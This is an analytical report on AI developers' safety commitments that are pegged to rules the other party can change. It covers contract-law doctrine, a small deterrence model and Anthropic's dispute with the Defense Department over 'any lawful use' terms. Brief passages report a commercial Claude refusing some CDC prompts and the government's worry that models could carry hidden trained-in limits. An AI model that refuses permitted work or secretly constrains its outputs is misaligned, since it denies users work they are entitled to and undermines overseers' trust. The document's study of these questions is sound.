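# AI safety commitments that depend on rules the other party can change

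## What it means to tie a promise to someone else's rule

Companies that develop advanced AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often promise limits on how customers may use those systems and on when the companies will release them. These promises appear in contracts, published principles and company safety documents. Some state the limit in full, while others define it by reference to an outside rule, which may be a statute, a government department's policy or whatever the rest of the industry does.

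Suppose a developer sells a model to a government department and wants to prevent a particular use, X. The contract might say "You may not use this for X" or "You may not use this for X where your own policy forbids it." If the department's policy forbids X on the day of signing, both versions rule out the same conduct. If the department rewrites its policy a year later to allow X, the first version still forbids X, but the second lets the department do it without changing the contract or breaking a promise.

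The second sentence is a pegged commitment, a promise that takes its content from an outside standard. The counterparty, here the department, is the party that the promise should restrain or answer to. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains a real example, a bar on letting the company's models direct autonomous weapons by themselves wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

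### Dated and floating references

A pegged commitment can refer to its standard in two ways. A floating reference uses the standard as it stands whenever somebody applies the promise, including any later changes. "Where your policy forbids it" is naturally read this way. A dated reference uses the standard as it stood on a stated day, so later changes don't affect the promise. "Where your policy of 1 March 2026 forbids it" is dated, and would have kept X off limits in the example above.

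Floating references are common and, for most purposes, sensible. People who sign a long contract cannot foresee how the market or the law will change over five years, and a floating reference saves them from renegotiating after each change. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, lets a buyer and seller tie the price to an agreed market or to a standard that a third party records. Open Casebook's *Formation* reprints the provision. If safety rules are getting stricter, a supplier who promises to follow "current safety rules" gives the customer more protection than one who promises to follow last year's.

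The same provision of the Code requires a party that sets a price alone to do so in good faith. American mortgage regulators go further. Under the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Requirements for alternative mortgage transactions*, which covers certain adjustable-rate loans, a lender who ties the rate to an index must choose one that the borrower can check and the lender does not control. The lender cannot use its own prime rate, but it can use a published prime rate, even if its own rate is one of several used to calculate it. The lender may also cut the rate at any time. The rule therefore allows the rate to change, but prevents the lender from controlling an increase that it would gain from.

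Disputes arise when the parties don't say which date's version of a rule they mean. The satellite-television company DIRECTV had its customers agree to take complaints to private arbitration, one customer at a time. The contract said the whole arbitration section would not apply if the "law of your state" made the ban on group claims unenforceable. California law did so when two customers there signed, but in 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the California rule conflicted with federal law and was invalid. In *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Imburgia* (2015), six justices read "law of your state" to mean valid state law, which no longer included the old rule, although they recognized that the parties had probably had that rule in mind. The majority noted that references to California law ordinarily include the legislature's power to change it. The parties could have chosen a superseded body of law,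 but nothing in their contract indicated that they had. The ruling rests partly on federal arbitration law, so it does not settle how courts must read every contract.

Judges disagree about the same question in statutes. A 1945 act gave international organizations the "same immunity" from lawsuits that foreign governments enjoy. That immunity was nearly absolute in 1945, but it later shrank to exclude commercial dealings. When Indian farmers and fishermen sued a development bank over pollution from a power plant it had financed, their case depended on which version applied. Chief Justice John Roberts chose the current one in the majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, 74 years after the act passed. He relied on a rule of thumb that a reference to a general subject follows later changes in the law, while a reference to a particular section of another statute adopts the text as it stood when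 the reference was enacted. Congress can also specify a date, as it did in a 1992 provision on land patents. Breyer (2019), dissenting in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, argued that no single rule fits every statute and that judges have to consider each statute's purpose.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that when a contract permits "lawful purposes", the phrase follows the law as it changes unless the contract says otherwise. Their best evidence is that freezing clauses exist. Under these clauses, which are found mainly in international investment agreements, only the law at the date of signing applies. Drafters would not need them if an ordinary mention of the law already meant the law on that date.

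They also rely on a 1911 Supreme Court case. A railroad had given a couple named Mottley free passes for life, Congress later banned free passes, and the Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the deal. The case gives the argument less support because it concerns a law that became stricter, and a new prohibition overrides a private contract however the contract is worded. When a law becomes looser, a party can usually keep following the older, stricter rule without breaking the law, and a contract can require it to. The choice between a dated and a floating reference matters most for a safety limit when the standard loosens.

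### When a promise leaves everything open

In American contract law, the extreme case is called an illusory promise, meaning words of promise that leave the speaker free to choose whether to perform. The doctrine appears in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow, though it does not bind them. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) sets out for students the Restatement's Section 2, which defines a promise as a showing of intent to act or refrain from acting in a specified way, made so that the other person may fairly take it as a commitment. Words that leave the speaker free to do as he likes do not meet this definition because they specify no way of acting.

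*Interchange Associates v. Interchange, Inc* (Callow, 1976) is a clear example from the Washington Court of Appeals. A group of investors agreed to serve as a company's directors for ten years "or until their sooner resignation". Nearly four years in, the owners removed them, and the investors sued to get their seats back. They lost because they could have resigned on any day, which meant they had promised nothing and the owners' promise in return was not binding either.

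Under a pegged commitment, the party must at least do something before it is free. Section 77 of the Restatement covers promises of this kind, in which the speaker keeps a choice between alternatives. Such a promise counts as consideration, the thing of value that each side must give for a bargain to bind, only if every alternative would have been worth bargaining for, or if there is a substantial possibility that events will remove the worthless ones before the speaker chooses. In that form, a pegged promise reads, "I will refrain from X, or I will change my policy and do X." The second alternative gives the other side nothing, so on this reading the promise counts as consideration only if there is a substantial possibility that something will prevent the policy change.

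*Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness, USA, Incorporated* (Prado, 2012) involved a similar arrangement. The gym chain's handbook sent all employment disputes to arbitration, and the chain kept the right to revise the handbook. John Carey, a former sales representative, sued over unpaid overtime, and the chain asked the court to enforce the arbitration rule. The federal appeals court refused, holding that the agreement was illusory under Texas law because the chain could hold employees to arbitration while keeping "its own escape hatch". The chain argued that it had to give notice of any change and that employees accepted changes by staying in their jobs. The judges found this insufficient because, even with notice, the chain could change the rule for a dispute already under way.

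A promise can still be enforceable, however, when one party can change the rules it depends on. Prado contrasted the gym's handbook with a Halliburton arbitration program that the Texas Supreme Court had upheld. Halliburton could also amend or end its program, but amendments did not apply to disputes it already knew about, and termination took effect only ten days after notice. These limits protected people already relying on the old terms, while still letting Halliburton change the rules. Other states may be more lenient. Prado noted that notice alone may be enough in Louisiana.

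Applying this doctrine to AI requires care about who holds the choice. A promise is illusory when the promisor keeps an unlimited choice. If the other side has the choice, a binding obligation can still result, as the treatise passage *Offers And Agreements In Which The Promisee Is Given An Option* (Chest of Books) explains for matters such as quantity and place of delivery. A department that promises not to do X where its own policy forbids X controls the standard for its own promise. A developer that assures the public its model will not do X where the department's policy forbids X cannot change that policy. The developer's assurance is therefore not illusory in the strict sense, even if the public ends up with just as little.

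The other caution is that an empty promise does not always void the whole agreement. It did in the cases above because that promise was all one side had given. A government customer also pays, and its payment can support the contract even if one of its promises is empty. A court would then have no reason to void the deal, and the empty clause would remain in the contract without binding the government.

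### Statutes, department policies and industry practice

The standards in AI promises fall at different points between the free choice of the resigning directors and an index that no lender controls.

A statute is the hardest to change. Congress has to pass a new one, and either the president has to sign it or two-thirds of both houses have to override a veto. A department can lobby against a statute but cannot repeal it. Courts can still change a statute's effect without a legislature acting, as they did for DIRECTV's customers.

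A department can change its own policy. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, as saying that the Pentagon can "change its own policies whenever it wants". Doing so takes staff time, draws objections from inside the department and perhaps brings some bad press. A field officer who wants to use a model for X cannot rewrite the policy, and for that officer it may be as fixed as a statute. It therefore matters who within the department wants the use.

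Some AI developers promise to keep a safeguard on terms that depend on what their competitors do, as in the competitor clauses of safety frameworks. No single party sets this standard, nobody votes on it, and often there is no text to consult. The promising company also helps to set it, because its own practice is part of the industry's. The mortgage regulators accepted a similar arrangement when they allowed a published prime rate to which the lender contributes. But that rate draws on several lenders' rates, and any borrower can look it up. There are only a few leading AI developers, so each has considerable influence on the standard. Each may also be waiting for the others to relax their safeguards before relaxing its own, in which case the standard can weaken without any company deciding that it should.

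### A small model of the cost

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. A forbidden use is worth *v* to the user. A user who breaks the limit gets caught with probability *q* and then loses *p*. Rewriting the standard costs *c*.

Under a dated limit, the user can refrain, which yields nothing, or breach the limit, which yields *v* − *qp* on average. Rewriting the standard does not help, because the limit refers to the old version, so the limit deters the user if *v* is below *qp*. Under a floating limit, the user can also rewrite the standard and then proceed openly, for a gain of *v* − *c*. A floating limit therefore deters the user only if *v* is below both *qp* and *c*.

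Take *v* = 100, *q* = 0.3 and *p* = 500, so the expected cost of a breach is 150. Let *c* be 10 for a department's own policy and 400 for a statute.

| Limit | Gain from a breach | Gain from rewriting | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | 100 − 150 = −50 | None; the old version still applies | Refrains |
| Floating, department policy (*c* = 10) | −50 | 100 − 10 = 90 | Rewrites the policy, then proceeds |
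| Floating, statute (*c* = 400) | −50 | 100 − 400 = −300 | Refrains |

The floating limit works as well as the dated one when it is tied to the statute, but it fails when it is tied to the policy, even with stronger enforcement. If the penalty rises from 500 to 5,000, or detection becomes certain, the user still pays 10 to rewrite the policy and gains 90. Spending more on monitoring doesn't help a developer in this position, because monitoring was already working.

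The statute's advantage shrinks if the use recurs, so a statute that would deter a single operation may not deter an ongoing program. The user has to rewrite the statute only once but gains *v* from each use. Five uses are worth 500, which exceeds the 400 needed to change the statute, while five breaches would lose 250 on average.

The model leaves out several things. Officials often obey a rule simply because it is the rule, without comparing *v* with anything. But a department may also rewrite a policy for reasons unrelated to the AI contract, which removes the limit with no extra effort. Reading the existing words more generously is also easier than rewriting them. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when a contract permits any lawful use, the government is the first to interpret what is lawful, and often the only one to do so at the time.

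### Six questions

The same six questions apply to every commitment in the chapters that follow.

1. Who can change the standard? The answer should name a person or body and say roughly what a change would cost them.

2. Is the reference dated or floating? A date beside the name of a document does not settle this, because the date may only identify the document. What counts is whether the promise requires anyone to keep following that version.

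3. Does it forbid anything not already forbidden? A promise to obey the law leaves the list of forbidden acts as it was. It may still add something, such as a right for the developer to end the contract after a violation.

4. Who interprets it? Two parties can agree on every word of a standard and disagree about whether a particular use falls under it. Somebody has to decide at the moment of use, and a court may give a different answer much later.

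5. Who would see a breach? This is the *q* of the model. Where only the user can see what the system is doing, *q* may be close to zero, and a dated limit then deters little better than a floating one.

6. What follows a breach or a change? For a breach the answer might be money, termination or nothing. As Tillipman explains, a contractor in an ordinary federal procurement must typically keep performing during a dispute and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. A change in the standard needs a separate answer, because under a floating reference it breaches nothing, and the developer has a remedy only if the contract provides one.

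## The savings-and-loan contracts: what happened when the US government changed the rules it had contracted on

The US government often signs contracts whose value depends on rules it can change. The leading case on what happens when it changes them is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loans, or thrifts, take deposits and lend mainly for houses. Many held long-term mortgages at low fixed rates when market rates rose, so they paid depositors more than they earned. Some 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured the deposits, had reserves of $4.55 billion by 1985. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the thrifts and oversaw FSLIC, estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion.

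### The promise

The Bank Board could not afford to close the failed thrifts, so it looked for healthy companies to take them over and offered favorable accounting treatment as part of the deal. A thrift must hold capital, roughly its assets minus its liabilities, to absorb losses. A failed thrift's debts exceeded its assets, so the Board let the buyer record the shortfall as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it toward required capital.

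In 1981 Glendale Federal, a profitable thrift with a net worth of $277 million, took over a Florida thrift whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million. If Glendale had not counted goodwill as an asset, it would have been insolvent by about $460 million on the day of the merger.

The treatment also created paper profits. The failed thrift's mortgages were worth less than their face value, and the buyer could book the recovery of that difference as a gain over about seven years while writing off the goodwill over as many as 40. If the difference and the goodwill were each $700 million, the buyer would record a gain of $100 million and a write-off of $17.5 million each year, for an annual profit of $82.5 million. After seven years the gains would stop, but the write-offs would continue for another 33.

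Congress ended this in 1989 with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA). The act required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3 percent of assets and excluded goodwill from that capital, with a partial allowance that ran out by 1995. Regulators seized and liquidated the thrifts belonging to two other buyers, Winstar and Statesman, for failing the new requirement. Glendale survived by raising private capital. All three companies sued the government for damages.

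The government replied that the merger documents had only recorded its policy at the time. Justice David Souter, who wrote the principal opinion, found this implausible. A clause in each agreement listed the documents that made up the deal, including the Board's resolutions and letters on accounting. Regulators also changed capital rules often, so Glendale would have been irrational to stake its existence on a policy that they remained free to drop at no cost.

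The accounting section of Winstar's contract adopted the regulations in force on the effective date "or as subsequently clarified, interpreted, or amended", and the government relied on those words. But the preceding sentences gave the Board's resolution approving the merger priority over any conflicting regulation, and the approved plan let Winstar write off its goodwill over 35 years. The contract therefore allowed the accounting rules to change, except for the goodwill treatment on which the deal depended.

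Statesman had also agreed to comply "in all material respects with all applicable statutes, regulations" and orders of the United States. Souter read this as an obligation to follow the new capital rules once they took effect. He thought the clause hardly necessary, since Statesman had to obey the law anyway, and he found nothing in it that stopped Statesman from claiming that the new law had put the government in breach. Howard and Versweyveld, who use the clause against OpenAI's reading of its Pentagon contract, call Souter's reading a 7–2 holding. Seven justices found the government liable, but only four signed the part of the opinion that interprets the clause.

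Different contract wording can produce the opposite result. In a later suit by Alfred D. Hughes and others, discussed in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, an appeals court held that the express terms of the alleged contract left the risk of regulatory change with the plaintiffs.

### What the government owed

No single opinion had the support of a majority of the Court. Justices Stevens, O'Connor and Breyer joined all or most of Souter's opinion. Justice Antonin Scalia, with Kennedy and Thomas, agreed that the government was liable, but for different reasons. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, and Ginsburg joined most of the dissent.

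Souter read the contracts as a promise to cover the thrifts' losses if the treatment ended. He did not think the agencies had promised that Congress would leave the law alone, which they had no power to do. In an example he borrowed from Oliver Wendell Holmes, someone who makes a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow cannot make it rain, but must pay if it doesn't. The thrifts accepted that FIRREA applied to them and asked only for compensation.

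The U.S. Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide how much the government owed in damages. A trial court set Glendale's award at about $909 million, but the case lasted until 2004, when the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most contract claims against the federal government, upheld an award of about $381 million.

Another thrift, Old Stone, asked for restitution, the return of what it had given the government under the deal. According to the law firm Venable, the court refused because Old Stone had kept performing after the breach and so had treated the breach as only partial. This is a problem for federal suppliers, who must typically keep performing during a dispute.

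The body that had changed the rule also did not pay the damages. The Department of Justice's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* (1998) concluded that the money for *Winstar* judgments should come from the FSLIC Resolution Fund. When somebody else's fund pays the damages, an official has less reason to hesitate before changing a standard than the total award would suggest.

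### A presidential policy with a date on it

A dispute over satellites is closer to the AI contracts, because the standard that changed was an executive policy, which the contract identified by date. In December 1985 NASA agreed with Hughes Communications to use its best efforts to launch ten of the company's satellites on the space shuttle by September 1994. The shuttle Challenger exploded the next month, and in August 1986 President Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching commercial satellites.

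Two clauses bore on the president's decision. One limited NASA's services to what was consistent with US law and "United States' Published Policy". The other committed NASA to schedule launches "in accordance with" the launch policy that the president had approved on August 6, 1982. A trial judge read the general clause as covering every later policy and ruled for the government. The Federal Circuit reversed in *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. the United States* (1993), holding that the specific, dated reference prevailed over the general one, since naming the 1982 policy would have been pointless if any later policy could replace it. The president could still change space policy, but NASA would have to bear the cost unless it had another defense.

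Hughes had originally sought $288.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Unit Sues NASA for Failure to Orbit Satellites*. It received $102,680,625, which the Federal Circuit upheld in *Hughes Communications Galaxy, Inc. v. United States* (2001). The sum covered the extra cost of using expendable rockets for five satellites, because even with its best efforts NASA could not have launched more than five in time. Hughes argued that a 1984 policy favoring commercial payloads would have put all ten into orbit. The judges answered that the contract included the 1982 priorities and did not mention the 1984 policy. Hughes therefore could not benefit from the 1984 policy, although the same fixed priorities had protected it from a worse one.

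### The unmistakability doctrine

The government raised four special defenses in *Winstar*. In two of them, it argued that a government cannot contract away certain powers, and that an agency needs express authority to give up such a power. Souter rejected both because the thrifts' contracts had not surrendered any power to regulate. The other two defenses, unmistakability and sovereign acts, took up more of the argument. Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts will not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax, unless it does so in unmistakable terms. The rule grew out of nineteenth-century disputes in which companies with state charters claimed that the charters implicitly exempted them from later taxes. In a modern example, an Indian tribe leased land to oil and gas companies and later taxed what they extracted. The leases did not mention taxes, and the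 Court refused to infer that the tribe had given up its power to impose them.

Souter decided whether the doctrine applied by asking whether enforcing the contract would limit a sovereign power. If a company whose contract exempts it from a tax wins a refund, the state has in effect lost the power to tax it. The contract must therefore grant the exemption in unmistakable terms, even though the company asks only for money. If the Army breaks a contract to buy food, awarding damages doesn't limit any sovereign power, and ordinary contract rules apply. Souter treated the thrifts' claims like the food contract, because Glendale would still have to meet the new capital standards if it won, and the government would only be paying for a risk it had agreed to carry.

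The government objected that large awards would deter Congress from passing needed regulation. Souter conceded that they might, but noted that Congress had authorized FSLIC to guarantee buyers against loss. He also thought the government would pay more for everything it bought if it were free to break its contracts.

Scalia doubted Souter's distinction. He argued that almost every contract can be described as a promise to pay if one fails to perform, so the category of "risk-shifting" agreements has no clear edge. He applied the unmistakability doctrine, which he saw as a presumption about what governments usually intend, and found that the thrifts had overcome it because regulatory treatment was what they had bargained for. On the government's reading, the agencies had promised to regulate in a certain way "for as long as we choose to regulate in this fashion", which Scalia called a classic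 illusory promise. Rehnquist thought that favorable treatment until the rules changed was still worth something to the thrifts. Scalia replied that the contracts set write-off periods of decades, and that nobody could read them as short-term promises.

Judging by their opinions, Souter would enforce a contract that shifts a risk in ordinary but not unmistakable language, and Scalia might not.

### The sovereign acts doctrine

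Under the sovereign acts defense, the government as contractor is not liable for what it does as a sovereign. In the main precedent, a 1925 case, a merchant named Horowitz bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, which had agreed to ship it within a certain time. The federal railroad administration then placed an embargo on silk freight, and the price fell before the goods arrived. Horowitz could not recover his loss because the same embargo would have excused a private seller, and he had no greater rights against the government.

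Souter's version of the defense has two stages. A court first asks whether the act was "public and general". An act qualifies if its effect on the government's own contracts was incidental to a broader purpose, but not if much of its effect was to free the government from its own promises. If the act qualifies, the government has only the excuse that a private party would have had, so it must still show that both sides took for granted that no such change would happen, and that it had not accepted the risk of one.

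FIRREA failed at both stages. Members of Congress had argued openly about canceling the goodwill agreements, and one complained of "changing the rules in the middle of the game". Souter wrote that a welfare purpose was not enough to make the act public and general, since Congress always claims one. The government also had no excuse for not performing. Capital rules had changed three times in 1982 alone, so nobody could have assumed that they would stay the same, and the contracts were meant to deal with such changes. O'Connor did not join the discussion of whether FIRREA was public and general, so that part has only three votes.

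### A commander's order at Fort Benning

The Federal Circuit's *Conner Bros. Construction Company, Inc. v. Pete Geren, Secretary of the Army* (2008) applied these tests to a military order. Conner was building a headquarters for the Army Rangers at Fort Benning, Georgia. On September 11, 2001, the regiment's commander restricted the Rangers' compound to mission-essential personnel and had Conner's workers removed. Other contractors returned to the base on September 17, but Conner could not resume all of its work until October 21. The Rangers were preparing to leave for Afghanistan in small groups, and the commander feared that construction crews would notice the departures. The Army gave Conner more time to finish but refused to pay $137,744 for the delay.

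Conner argued that an order directed at one contractor could not be public and general. The judges disagreed, because the number of contracts affected is not decisive. They considered the order's purpose and whom it affected. The restrictions also kept out journalists and civilians, who had no contracts with the Army. The Army gained no money from the restrictions and still wanted the building. The judges contrasted this with "change of heart" cases, in which the government had simply decided that a deal was unwise. In one, the Forest Service had ended a timber contract because it expected environmental damage, and the government's defense had failed.

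Conner might have done better at the second stage. Its contract promised facilities that would be "unoccupied and vacant" during construction, and Conner argued on appeal that the Army had thereby accepted the risk of a shutdown. The judges refused to consider the argument because Conner had not raised it before the contract appeals board.

### Does a change in department policy count?

A rewritten department policy can pass the test in principle, because courts have accepted executive acts since 1865. That year, surveyors lost a claim over the withdrawal of troops from Indian country, and Conner later lost a claim over a single commander's order. But an internal policy is less likely to pass than a statute or a security order. It governs the department's own staff and may not affect outsiders, so it can lack the wide reach that helped the Army in Conner's case.

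The reason for the change would probably decide most disputes. If a department revised its rules on autonomous weapons for all its forces after studying an enemy's capabilities, and one supplier's contract suffered as a side effect, the department could make a respectable argument that the act was public and general. If it revised the rules because that supplier's terms obstructed its plans, the case would resemble the canceled timber contract. Rewriting the policy for every supplier at once would not help the department, since FIRREA covered the whole thrift industry and still failed the test.

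Changes of policy have not easily freed agencies from their contracts. FindLaw's summary of *Stockton E. Water Dist. v. US* describes a suit over water that the federal government had agreed to supply. The government claimed an implicit authority to reallocate the water after a change in law and policy. The appeals court rejected that defense on the record before it, along with the sovereign acts defense.

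But a department needs no defense if the contract already leaves the matter to its policy. In the Federal Circuit's *Garco Construction, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2017), a builder had agreed to follow an Air Force base's access policy. Tighter security then kept a subcontractor's workers with felony records off the site, and the builder got no adjustment to its contract. A separate opinion objected that the majority had never applied the sovereign acts doctrine.

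### Later prohibition and later permission

In 1871, a railroad gave the Mottleys free passes to settle an injury claim. In 1906, Congress amended the law on railroad rates so that everyone had to pay the published fare in cash. In *Louisville & Nashville R. Co. v. Mottley* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this requirement to existing contracts because private parties bargain subject to Congress's power and could otherwise defeat a law in advance by contracting around it. Unlike the thrifts, which sued the government that had changed the law, the Mottleys sued the railroad.

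In both cases a new law prohibited what a contract required. If a contract instead prohibits a use of AI that a law or policy later permits, the customer can still refrain from that use without breaking any rule.

| Change in the rule | What the contract requires | Can the promise still be kept lawfully? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law comes to forbid an act | Doing it | No | Performance stops; damages depend on who took the risk |
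| The law comes to permit an act | Not doing it | Yes | A dated limit still applies; a floating limit lapses |
| The law comes to require an act | Not doing it | No | Performance stops; damages depend on who took the risk |

The department in the earlier example promised not to use a model for X where its policy of 1 March 2026 forbids X. If the department later allows X, the sovereign acts defense fits poorly, because that defense excuses obstructions to performance, and allowing X does not stop the department from keeping its promise. If Congress ordered the department to do X with that model, the dispute would resemble *Winstar*.

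The department might instead argue that a promise not to use a lawful weapon gives up part of its military power and so must be made in unmistakable words. Under Souter's test, the promise seems closer to the Army's food contract, because it covers one company's product and leaves the department free to do X by other means. But none of these cases decided that question, and judges would probably be far more reluctant to halt a military operation than to award money.

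Howard and Versweyveld suggest that even an explicit clause freezing the law might not bind the government, because *Conner Bros.* describes the sovereign acts defense as inherent in every government contract. The Federal Circuit described the defense in almost the same words in its 1993 satellite case but still enforced the dated policy. It left open whether the defense might succeed on other grounds.

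Money would be a poor remedy for a developer in any case. Hughes could prove its loss with the cost of substitute rockets, and Glendale had a bank whose value could be estimated. But if a department used a developer's model for X, the developer might still have received every payment due under the contract. It would have trouble showing a financial loss, even though it had lost the limit it had bargained for.

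## Anthropic's fixed prohibitions and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic set two prohibitions on the US Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Neither prohibition referred to the department's own rules. The department asked Anthropic to drop both prohibitions, and Anthropic refused.

### The 2025 agreements and the January 2026 memorandum

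In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, one of four of that size with leading AI developers. Tillipman describes Anthropic's as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the government's main rulebook for contracts. The usual statute on contract disputes does not cover these agreements, so each side has only the remedies and termination rights it negotiates.

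The department was already using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to a defense version of Anthropic's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco, describes the arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

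On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum setting out a new AI strategy that conflicted with that policy (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that the Department of War must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" within 180 days, by July 8.

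Under that language, a supplier can prohibit only uses that the law already prohibits. In the same memorandum, Hegseth told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not found in a statute. A limit tied to department policy would therefore have depended on rules that the department could now quickly waive.

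The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar term. According to Tillipman, its clause would extend the "any lawful" standard to civilian purchases and bar AI systems from refusing outputs or analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". It would cover refusals trained into a model as well as limits written in a contract. The clause was still a draft in March 2026.

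### What Anthropic prohibited

Anthropic's policy for the department was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. A developer can therefore still loosen its fixed prohibitions, but the other party can't loosen them without the developer's agreement.

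Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defended the weapons limit on the grounds that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, though he wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. He had offered to work with the department on improving the systems, but it had not accepted. This objection could disappear as the technology improves.

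Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance because it conflicts with democratic values, and this objection explains why the company would not accept wording tied to the law. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can easily combine them into a detailed picture of any person's life. A contract that barred only unlawful surveillance would permit this as long as the purchases stayed legal.

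The department denied wanting either use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By Parnell's account of the law, Anthropic's surveillance limit forbade only what was already illegal. Amodei held that the law allowed the analysis of purchased data, which the limit also covered. "Any lawful use" would settle that disagreement in the department's favor, because the department would be the first to decide what was lawful.

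Anthropic's wording also had gaps. Amodei did not specify in his statement how many people surveillance must cover to count as "mass". Enforcement was even weaker, since Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model, or the risk scores that Claude Gov gave each prompt.

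### The case for the government

The strongest argument for the government is about democratic control. Voters can choose and remove the president and Congress, who make the laws on war and surveillance, but they have no such power over the managers of an AI company. A supplier that forbids a lawful operation because it thinks the law is out of date replaces the legislature's judgment with its own. Amodei himself wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

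The objection does not depend on whether Anthropic's two limits are wise, because another supplier could claim the same right and forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally. A department that bought from several developers would have to follow several sets of private rules, and commanders would have to remember which model they could use for what. Hegseth put the complaint more harshly, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

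The government also argued that a supplier's limits are dangerous during operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call in real time for permission for any exception to a red line. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably see the required call as giving the supplier a veto.

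Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeals ruling, media reports in the record identified the contractor as Palantir, a data company that supplies Claude to the military. The reports identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

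In another incident in 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic's safeguards had unintentionally interfered with government work.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

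### Replies to the government

The operational argument is strong against a veto that a supplier can use without warning, but much weaker against a limit the department knew about when it agreed to the terms. Apart from the offer of exceptions, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in the chain of command beyond its usage policy. Before the department took any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about. Anthropic had also worked with the government to fix the health agency's problem.

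Once the Pentagon has a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it first. In court, the government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could disable a model mid-operation and argued instead that a new version might contain hidden changes.

That risk is real, but the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. An "any lawful use" clause would not remove the risk, because a company could sign the contract and still train hidden limits into the model. Testing would address the risk more directly.

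Anthropic answered the argument from democratic control partly by pointing out that the department could buy elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. Amodei had also said that the choice of contractor was the department's to make, and had offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic can decide what it sells without taking any control of military policy from the department.

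The reply works only if the department can switch to another supplier. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. While the department has no replacement, a supplier's refusal does constrain policy.

Amodei's point about outdated law answers the democratic argument more directly. The government's case rests on the assumption that elected officials decided to permit whatever the law permits. But many surveillance rules date from a time when nobody could easily combine millions of scattered records, so Congress may never have considered whether to allow it. Congress also had not voted for the "any lawful use" requirement, which came from a cabinet secretary's memorandum.

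Still, a company's objection cannot replace a democratic decision. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should answer these questions, because statutes are debated publicly and last longer than contracts. Democratic control is a good reason for the department to choose a supplier with fewer limits, and a reason for Congress to legislate. It is a much weaker reason to penalize a company that declines the terms.

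### What the refusal cost

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that Claude was essential.

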